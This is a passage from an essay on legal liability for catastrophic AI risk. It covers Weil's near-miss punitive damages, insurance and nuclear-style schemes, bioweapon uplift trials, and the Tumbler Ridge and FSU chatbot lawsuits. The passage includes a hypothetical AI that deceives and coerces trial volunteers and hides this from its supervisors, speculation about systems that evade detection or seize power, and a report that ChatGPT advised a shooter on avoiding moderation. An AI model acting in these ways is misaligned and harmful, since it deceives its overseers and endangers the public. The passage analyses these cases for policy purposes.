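The post proposes that frontier developers share liability for whatever the responsible company cannot pay, which would give them a reason to watch one another. If four other developers, each also worth $300 billion, shared the excess in the example, the precaution would save each of them $1.5 billion, or $6 billion in total. They would then have good reason to insist on it. But all five companies together could pay only 15% of the loss.

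### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the most developed plan for closing the gap. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that developers should bear the full cost of the risks they create, including risks of losses they could never pay.

Weil begins with strict liability. A negligence claimant has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe. Courts also ask narrow questions about care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Weil points out that after a road accident they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but never whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. He proposes that courts or legislatures treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood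 AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would give developers a reason to look for new precautions as well as take the established ones.

Next, the law would require liability insurance, in amounts that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it could afford a policy or persuade investors to put up enough capital to do without one. Insurance raises A in the formula. It also gives a say in the release to an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk. But in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the usual limit on coverage at about $10 billion. That would pay for about a thousand deaths at the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life.

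For losses above the limit, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He would use them in near-miss cases, where an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. In his example, a drug company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures a hundred of these participants, who sue.

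Each of the 100 claimants has suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each claimant also receives $20 million in punitive damages. The companies responsible therefore pay part of the cost before any catastrophe occurs, while they still have the money and a court can still order them to pay.

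The size of the loss that damages can cover this way depends on how often near misses happen. If a type of system causes a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, damages in each case need to cover only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. With an insurance limit of $10 billion per case, damages could then cover a $10 trillion loss. With ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover only $100 billion. The developer in the earlier example could add its own $300 billion to the insurance, so about 33 near misses per catastrophe would be enough to cover the full $10 trillion.

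The award would also depend on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one. Punitive damages should be high if the best way to stop the system from tricking volunteers would also make a catastrophe less likely, and low if it would not. The original article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

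### Would near-miss damages work?

In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the constitutional right to due process limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. Weil replies that punitive damages exist to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little, and that this purpose doesn't depend on malice. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness and warn companies in advance. The warning might also satisfy the Constitution, because the Court's concern is partly about fair notice.

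He does not expect judges to make the change on their own. Two better-known scholars, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, argued decades ago for basing punitive damages on deterrence, and the courts did not follow them. He also says that legislatures almost never pass laws that make it easier to sue, but he hopes that future political demand for action on AI will make liability look moderate compared with a ban.

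The calculation is another weak point. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. As with Hand's formula, the result would depend on which side's expert the court believed. A company facing such uncertainty might choose to spend money on good lawyers rather than on safety research.

Weil answers that any policy on AI risk assumes some estimate of its size, even if nobody writes the estimate down. A jury knows how one system failed, while a regulator writing rules in advance doesn't. Juries' errors also matter less than they seem to, as long as the errors don't consistently lean one way, because companies respond to the damages they expect on average. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulation avoids the problem, but a regulator often needs less precision than a jury. An agency can require the $2 billion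 precaution if it is satisfied that the precaution prevents more than $2 billion of expected harm, whereas a jury has to settle on a figure.

Heavy damages for small incidents could also lead companies to prevent only small incidents. A developer might train a model to stop telling clumsy lies that people catch, but leave it able to tell more convincing ones. Weil would limit large punitive damages to cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This restricts the damages to relevant incidents, but it cannot make a company fix a danger that never shows up in a lawsuit. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this problem.

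The most serious difficulty is that there may be no warning incidents. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems will try to seize power and fail, and that others will care so much about a narrow goal that they don't mind getting caught. He added that liability for near misses can work even if none occur, because a developer that expects to pay for them will take care to avoid them.

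If developers are confident that near misses will be rare, however, they have little to fear from damages, and Weil accepts that other policies would then be necessary. He mentions requiring advance approval, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that some dangerous behaviour comes to light before it causes a disaster, but it provides little evidence about a system clever enough to wait before behaving dangerously.

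### What insurers will cover

Weil's plan needs insurers willing to sell the policies, but many spent 2025 and 2026 trying to stop covering AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account. More than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and by April state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of requests for such exclusions. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose coverage because of an accusation alone. Other insurers seem to want only the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

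AI developers have little insurance of their own. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, and specialist AI insurers offer no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

CSIS gives two main reasons for insurers' retreat. Insurance works by pooling losses that happen independently, so that customers who have no fire pay for the one who does, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could harm ten thousand customers' businesses at once. Insurers also cannot see how a customer uses AI or whether the customer has safeguards, so they have to guess what premium to charge.

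The retreat may not last. In May 2026, leading insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears about insuring AI were exaggerated or unwarranted. They said existing policies were already paying some claims, and they expected a separate AI market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. One of the remedies CSIS recommends is to have licensed private bodies verify AI systems, an approach that its sponsor, Fathom, promotes.

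The new exclusions change little for catastrophes. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly already exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer would also have little reason to insure against losses it doesn't expect to pay. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks.

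Stricter liability makes many people pay for insurance twice, a cost that Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, says most tort scholars overlook. Many injured people already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If AI companies become strictly liable, their insurers cover the same injuries again, and the companies recover the premiums through higher prices. The public gains only if the added safety is worth more than the extra insurance costs. This argument is strongest for everyday injuries, where the main purpose of liability is compensation and the victim's hospital bill gets paid either way. It is weaker against Weil, who wants liability mainly to prevent disasters that would overwhelm the victims' insurers too.

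Investors might take on some of the risk that insurers refuse. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive high yearly payments from the developer. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. The yearly payments would depend on an independent rating of the developer's safety. If investors demand 10% to 14% a year, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.05% of a $10 trillion loss.

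### The state as insurer

When private insurers cannot cover a risk, governments often do. Trout's 2024 proposal would require developers of the largest AI models to buy this coverage from the government. Before each training run, the developer would pay a fee based on the risk, and in return the government would cover losses from a disaster.

The fee would restore the incentive that bankruptcy removes. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss would mean a fee of $100 billion. The $2 billion precaution would halve the fee, so the developer would take the precaution. Or it might abandon the model, since even the reduced fee of $50 billion is a sixth of its assets. Abandoning it would be right if the model was worth less than the risk.

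The proposal depends on estimating the risk correctly. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method pays more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted, so someone who expects most others to answer honestly does best by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could leave out a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout prefers the fee to Weil's damages because a company would know the amount before it acted and could see which risks to reduce to lower it. However, the survey method is largely untested for this purpose, and no method can extract knowledge that the experts don't have.

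### Lessons from nuclear power

Governments faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors. A severe accident could cost more than the companies owned and more than insurers would cover. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that nuclear liability schemes of this type make the reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and direct all claims to it, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was responsible.

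Under the American scheme, each operator carries private insurance, and if an accident uses that up, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute. Together these two layers now provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any larger loss. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Act, which now runs until 2065. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on what the industry owes does not limit the damage an accident can do.

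Removing the cap on liability would not give a company the money to pay. Japan set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the plant's operator, Tepco, could not pay the claims. The Japanese government had to advance the money for compensation and take control of the company.

The US government also priced its backing crudely, charging reactor operators a fixed amount per unit of each plant's maximum power. Trout notes that this gave them no reason to run a plant more safely, since operators with equally powerful reactors paid the same amount however carefully they ran them.

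Trout nevertheless took Price-Anderson as the model for AI in a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for AI catastrophes, and the law would cap their liability and require them to insure. Even without a legal cap, bankruptcy limits what a company pays. If the cap is well above the company's assets and insurance covers the difference, victims receive more than they would from an uninsured company with no cap.

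Weil rejects the comparison. He argues that nuclear liability can concentrate on paying victims because engineers and regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, he says, so developers need to be liable for the whole risk. He is right about the purpose of AI liability, but both plans are limited by how much cover the insurance market can provide. If the developer in the example bought $20 billion of cover, it could pay $320 billion instead of $300 billion. Even if the premium fully reflected the risk, the precaution would save the developer $1.6 billion, which is still less than the precaution costs.

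AI would also be harder to fit into such a scheme. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and an accident happens at one of them. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no regulator in common. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". CSIS therefore recommends writing the definition into law before any disaster and making federal money available only after the industry's own is spent. It cites an industry group's rough proposal for $500 million in private insurance and a shared fund in the low tens of billions.

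Despite these differences, the basic problem is the same, and it also arises outside nuclear power. Britain set up a state-backed insurance pool for terrorism in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove insurers out of the market, and the United States created federal support for terrorism insurance in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Size alone therefore doesn't make an AI risk new. The answer to the sixth question, whether a remedy still works, is no for any loss of several trillion dollars. The victims of a pandemic would go unpaid whether it began with an ordinary laboratory accident or with a germ that an AI had helped to design.

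### When no court remains

Extinction is the extreme case. It would leave nobody to sue, no judge and no insurer, and Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against it too. If a state charged developers for the risk of extinction, the charge would in effect be a tax, which could fund prevention but not compensation.

Weil's near-miss damages would require a court to value the loss before it happens, but in almost every state, American law doesn't count what a life is worth to the person living it. When someone dies, the estate can sue for what the person suffered before death, and close relatives can sue for their own losses, but nobody can sue for the lost life itself. As Weil explained to AXRP, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would therefore be zero, because there would be no medical bills and no bereaved relatives. He doubts that any court would actually reach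 that conclusion, but he would change the statutes to count the lost lives.

A project can be an excellent investment for its developer and still be bad for the world. Weil imagines one with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. For a company worth $300 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is an expected loss of only $300,000. But at $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. The expected loss to the world is therefore $80 billion, which exceeds the expected profit even without counting anyone who might have been born later.

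Losses too large for anyone to pay can also occur without AI. A large enough nuclear war, or a plague engineered without AI, could leave nobody to bring a claim.

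## Biological weapons made with AI help

Anyone who deliberately starts an epidemic breaks several laws, however they learned to do it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Each member state must also ban the same conduct on its own territory. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. A private attacker would be prosecuted mainly under national criminal law.

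The main American law against biological weapons is section 175 of the federal criminal code. Anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life, and attempts, threats and conspiracies carry the same penalty. It is a lesser offence to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can therefore act before anyone releases an agent, and for the lesser offence they don't have to prove that the owner planned to release it.

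Section 842(p) of the same code forbids teaching someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological one, if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular pupil intends to use it for one. The law grew out of Senator Feinstein's 1995 proposal on bomb-making information.

Other rules restrict materials. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold any of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government and have their staff vetted. Legis1 (2026), summarising a July report by the Congressional Research Service, notes that no other single federal law enforces biosecurity. The rest is a patchwork of official guidance and the industry's own rules.

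The patchwork includes checks on DNA orders. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. In April 2024 the White House science office required laboratories with federal life-science grants to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders this way (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the framework's revision or replacement within 90 days. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to the science office in June 2026 that more than 400 days had passed and nobody could tell whether a new version existed. The Congressional Research Service could not find out either.

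A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would make gene synthesis screening mandatory. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to get a dangerous order past the supplier. In spring 2026, AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action since the bill's introduction.

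Suppose a man uses a chatbot to help him make a pathogen and then releases it in an airport. He is a legal person, his act broke several criminal laws, and his conversations with the chatbot may prove his intent better than any witness could. Causation is harder to prove, because investigators would have to show that the outbreak was not natural and trace it to him, but they would face the same task if he had learned from textbooks. There would also be many injured parties. AI therefore adds no new difficulty on the first five of the six questions.

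### What AI adds to a novice's ability

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the measured gain in someone's ability to do a harmful task with AI help. The first well-known trials, from early 2024, tested written planning. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack, some using a chatbot and the internet and others using only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference between the plans. OpenAI set related tasks for 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by less than one point on a ten-point scale, which could have been due to chance.

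Results from planning exercises changed in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own trials, AI help notably improved novices' plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and that this contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The paper also notes that earlier trials had as few as eight to ten participants. In July, OpenAI also applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT's agent as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

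Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial, in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Expert scores existed for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a novice who learned to use them better could have gained more. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

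All of that work took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. They received no laboratory training except in safety.

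Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders people, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. But the models often gave wrong technical details, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

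The results of the two trials are fairly consistent. Mid-2025 models could supply much of an expert's knowledge but little of the manual skill that comes from practice, and a virus has to be made by hand. Making one is also only part of an attack. But both trials used models that are now more than a year old, and eight weeks is a short time for a determined attacker. Legis1 notes that AI can now run laboratory experiments with little human oversight. If machines do the bench work, a novice's lack of skill will matter less, though whoever owns the machines could still check what they are making.

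### A safeguard that no statute mentions

Few people have tried to cause mass death with a germ, and most of them failed. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo and killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for years at an army laboratory.

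The scarcity of people like Ivins has protected the public at least as well as section 175 has. Bioweapons law rests on the assumption that hardly anyone can commit the crime. Legislators never had to write that down, just as they never had to write down the age check in Lessig's shop. The few people who can commit the crime have usually spent years in universities and laboratories, among colleagues who might notice something odd.

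An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that in a population of a billion adults, one in ten million would like to start a plague, which makes a hundred people. Suppose also that one adult in 10,000 has the skill, and that skill and malice are unrelated. The expected number of people with both is then

100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01

so there is probably nobody. If AI extended the skill to one adult in a hundred, the expected number would rise to one, although not a single person had become more malicious. If AI only multiplied the number of skilled people by 1.4, in line with the laboratory trial's best estimate, the expected number would rise from 0.01 to 0.014.

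AI could also make an attacker harder to notice. Someone who lacks a skill normally has to recruit a person who has it, and anyone they approach might call the police. A chatbot can answer their questions without anyone else knowing, unless the company that runs it is monitoring the conversation.

Punishment, the usual response to a crime that becomes easier, works badly here. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him over the 2001 anthrax attacks. A longer sentence won't deter a person who expects to die in his own attack or who wants civilisation to end. Ten times as many prosecutors might deter an extortionist, but they would do little to stop this kind of attacker unless they caught him while he was still preparing. His estate also couldn't pay for the harm done by an epidemic. The answer to the sixth question, whether a remedy works, is therefore no, as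 it was in 2001.

### Whether the developer answers for the user

Since the attacker will often be dead or penniless, the victims are likely to sue the company whose model helped him. To win a negligence claim, they would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it could have foreseen this kind of harm, and that the attacker's own crime did not break the chain of causation. The most similar pending cases concern shootings.

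On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and wounded 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged her descriptions of gun violence, but she opened another. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's main allegation, not yet tested in court, that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and its leaders refused.

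Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia followed in September. The province is claiming its own costs, including the price of a new school, much as it has claimed the costs of the opioid crisis from drug makers (Lee, 2026, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*). OpenAI first argued that the families' cases belong in a Canadian court. It has also asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits on the grounds that it had no legal duty to alert the police.

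Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes that second argument, which became public on 7 December. OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

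The comparison with psychotherapists matters because American law doesn't normally require anyone to warn a stranger that someone else may harm them. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) created the best-known exception. A patient at a university hospital told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect identifiable people from a patient who seriously endangers them. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior 2026) counts 29 states that now impose such a duty and 17 more that allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

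Lior would extend a narrow version of the duty to AI companies, starting with conversations that their automated systems have already flagged. Therapists must break a strong promise of confidentiality to warn the police, but AI companies promise their users much less. She admits that the duty would be hard to apply. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and a company with millions of users, many of whom write about violence and never commit any, would raise many false alarms. A broad duty could also persuade companies to stop monitoring so that they don't learn of threats, though Lior expects courts to recognize that such ignorance is deliberate.

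*Tarasoff* fits a biological attack poorly because nobody can identify a pandemic's victims in advance. But a duty to tell the police doesn't require a named victim, and a legislature can create that duty directly. Lee points out that British Columbia could pass a law in a single session requiring companies to report such threats, while its lawsuit may take years. A reporting law would be an ordinary legal change, so existing law is strained at most on this point.

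Causation would still not be easy to prove. The province's complaint says that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting, but the police received such a call about the man who later killed Tarasoff, and they let him go. The plaintiffs will have to show what the police would have done in June 2025 and that it would still have mattered eight months later.

OpenAI's argument about psychotherapists also addresses only part of the case. The families accuse the company of aiding the shooter as well as failing to report her, and the magazine Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. A company doesn't need a special relationship with strangers to owe them reasonable care in what its own product does. If the plaintiffs can prove that ChatGPT gave real help, they may not need to rely on *Tarasoff*.

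### The attacker's crime as a defence

Even a careless company can argue that the criminal caused the deaths. In LMU's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*, law professor Colin Doyle says the legal system generally disfavours holding a company responsible for other people's independent actions. But the argument fails if the risk of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot defend itself by saying that the stranger chose to attack the guest.

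A developer whose model helped to make a bioweapon would be in much the same position as the hotel. The leading companies publish safety policies that name biological weapons as a danger, and they test their models for that danger before release. Those tests are valuable, but they make it almost impossible for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen such an attack.

The developer's best defence would probably be that its model made no difference. In lawsuits over toxic chemicals, American courts often estimate this from group data. If people exposed to a chemical fall ill RR times as often as everyone else, the chance that the chemical caused a particular victim's illness is roughly

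1 − 1/RR

A civil claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the relative risk (RR) must exceed 2. The laboratory trial's best estimate is 1.4, which gives a chance of about 30% that the attacker would have failed without the model, so a claim against the developer would fail. The top of the plausible range, 2.62, gives 62%, and the claim would succeed.

A court could, however, use the attacker's own conversations with the model instead of relying on averages. They might show that he had been stuck for months until he learned from the model what he was doing wrong, which would be better evidence than any trial of undergraduates. This evidence would exist only if he or the company had kept the conversations.

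### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida is investigating whether a developer can be guilty of a user's crime. Prosecutors there accuse Phoenix Ikner of killing two people and injuring several others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, says Ikner asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest. Uthmeier added that if a person had given the same answers, his prosecutors would have charged that person with murder.

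*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on Florida law, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a person in committing a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. But a human adviser would face a murder charge only if he knew what his advice was for and meant to help. ChatGPT is not a legal person and cannot be guilty, so prosecutors would need to show that OpenAI's staff had that knowledge and intention. Uthmeier has said that he will look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The last of these is a question for negligence law, and negligence does not make anyone an accomplice to murder.

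The Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) suggests how hard this will be. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued several internet platforms that the group had used. The Court unanimously held that the platforms had not aided and abetted the attack merely by offering everyone the same service while knowing that some users were terrorists. The case concerned a federal civil statute, so it doesn't bind Florida's courts, but the Court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting that apply well beyond that statute.

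OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet. This uses the idea of marginal risk as a legal defence, and it is only partly convincing. The information's availability affects whether the help made a difference and whether anyone should have suspected the person asking, but it doesn't excuse a helper who knew what that person planned. For example, a gun-shop clerk who knows that a customer is planning a massacre and tells him when the campus is busiest is not innocent just because the timetable is online.

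The evidence of knowledge is stronger in the Canadian case, where reviewers discussed the user's account months before she killed anyone. In a civil suit over the Florida shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Uthmeier himself seems unsure that existing law is enough. In September 2026, with the investigation still open, he said he would ask for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

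The federal ban on teaching would raise the same problem for a biological attack, because a developer normally knows only that some of its users are dangerous. That might change if a company's reviewers concluded that a particular user was trying to make a weapon, but left the account open and the model kept answering. Prosecutors would then at least be able to identify people who knew what the user was trying to do.

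### Open weights

All these theories of liability weaken once a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can then run the model on their own computers, where the publisher cannot refuse a request, close an account or call the police. With some skill, they can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses anything. The publisher never learns of their plans, so it lacks the kind of knowledge that *Tarasoff* and the aiding and abetting statutes depend on.

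A claimant could still argue that publishing the model was careless. Learned Hand's comparison applies to that decision too, and the burden of not publishing includes losing everything that researchers and small companies would have done with the model. The court would then have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from trials like those above. A claimant who won could have trouble collecting the money, because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a Chinese court seems very unlikely to enforce an American judgment for a trillion dollars.

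A single careful company can't solve this problem. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar complained about the newer version of ChatGPT after a series of cautious answers and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that account is right, the safeguards drove her away from the one company that had already noticed her. Someone planning a biological attack could likewise switch to an open-weight model, and no company could see their later questions.

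Stricter liability would make some publishers more cautious about future models, but no court can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Ordinary legal change can't fix that, but this doesn't necessarily make the risk new, because the comparison should be with the world before AI, when nobody monitored the readers of a microbiology textbook. Companies that run their own models gave the police a new source of warnings, and open weights remove it. Open models do differ from a textbook in how much help they provide, since a model can analyze a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong.

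### A change of degree or a change of kind

On the six questions, the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack is amplified. The wrongdoer, the wrong and the victims are the same as they would be without AI. The law fails only on the remedy, and it already failed there before AI. The developer's liability is strained because courts have not settled what an AI company owes to the victims of its users, though courts or a legislature could settle it.

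But if AI raised the number of people able to start a plague from a few thousand to a few million, it would seem odd to say that the risk had merely grown. A society can live with a crime it has no way to deter if almost nobody can commit it, but not if one person in a hundred can. In the invented example, only a number changed, from 0.01 to 1, but that turned an unlikely disaster into a probable one.

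The reply is right about policy, because hiring more prosecutors would not be enough here. A single successful attack could kill millions, and the attacker may not care what happens to him afterwards. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Harm-based law can therefore be nearly useless against an amplified risk.

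The reply is less persuasive as a claim about AI's effect on the law, because deterrence would fail just as badly if cheap laboratory kits or better textbooks had spread the same skill. AI is removing the scarcity of skill that made this old weakness tolerable, and trials are needed to measure how fast. The only large laboratory trial so far found an effect too small to distinguish from chance, but it used models that have since been surpassed. The next such trial could reasonably change a government's priorities a good deal.

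It would not change which measures are likely to work. Those measures have to stop the attacker before the release, and someone working alone with an open-weight model may still have to order DNA from a company that can refuse the order. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would probably do more to stop such an attacker than any increase in the penalties under section 175, and it would apply whichever model the attacker used.

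## AI persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is usually legal, so harm-based law applies only to certain kinds of it. Fraud requires a false statement that the victim relied on, and defamation requires a false statement about a particular person. Deceptive trade practice laws, which state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission enforce, forbid companies from misleading consumers about anything important to their choices. Undue influence can occur without a lie. If a carer uses an old man's dependence on her to get into his will, a court can set the will aside, but someone has to show that he was vulnerable or under pressure. Election laws forbid intimidating voters and, in many states, misleading them about when or how to vote. Impersonation rules forbid posing as someone else, and campaign finance rules require advertisers to name themselves, so both need an identifiable speaker.

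AI makes most of these wrongs cheaper without changing them. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Investigators traced the calls to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million over false caller ID information, but a state jury later acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Prosecutors could have brought the same charges if he had hired a human impressionist. AI therefore amplifies an existing risk from this sort of deception. The deception will be harder to punish if more of the callers are abroad or untraceable, but ordinary phone scams already posed that problem.

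American law also leaves many political lies unpunished. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals and refused to exclude lies in general from the First Amendment's protection of speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material under the same amendment. Candidates lied about their opponents long before AI, so this gap in the law isn't new either.

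### Harm to one person in conversation

Lawsuits have progressed further when a chatbot harmed one identifiable person. The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at fourteen after months of talking to chatbots that imitated fictional characters. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that chatbot output is speech and that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

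The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the judge found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that an algorithm carries out its owner's choice when it removes posts with a certain viewpoint. She added that if the owner lets an AI decide what counts as hateful, perhaps no human has chosen to express anything. The judge thought the chatbot was closer to the second case, and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output was speech.

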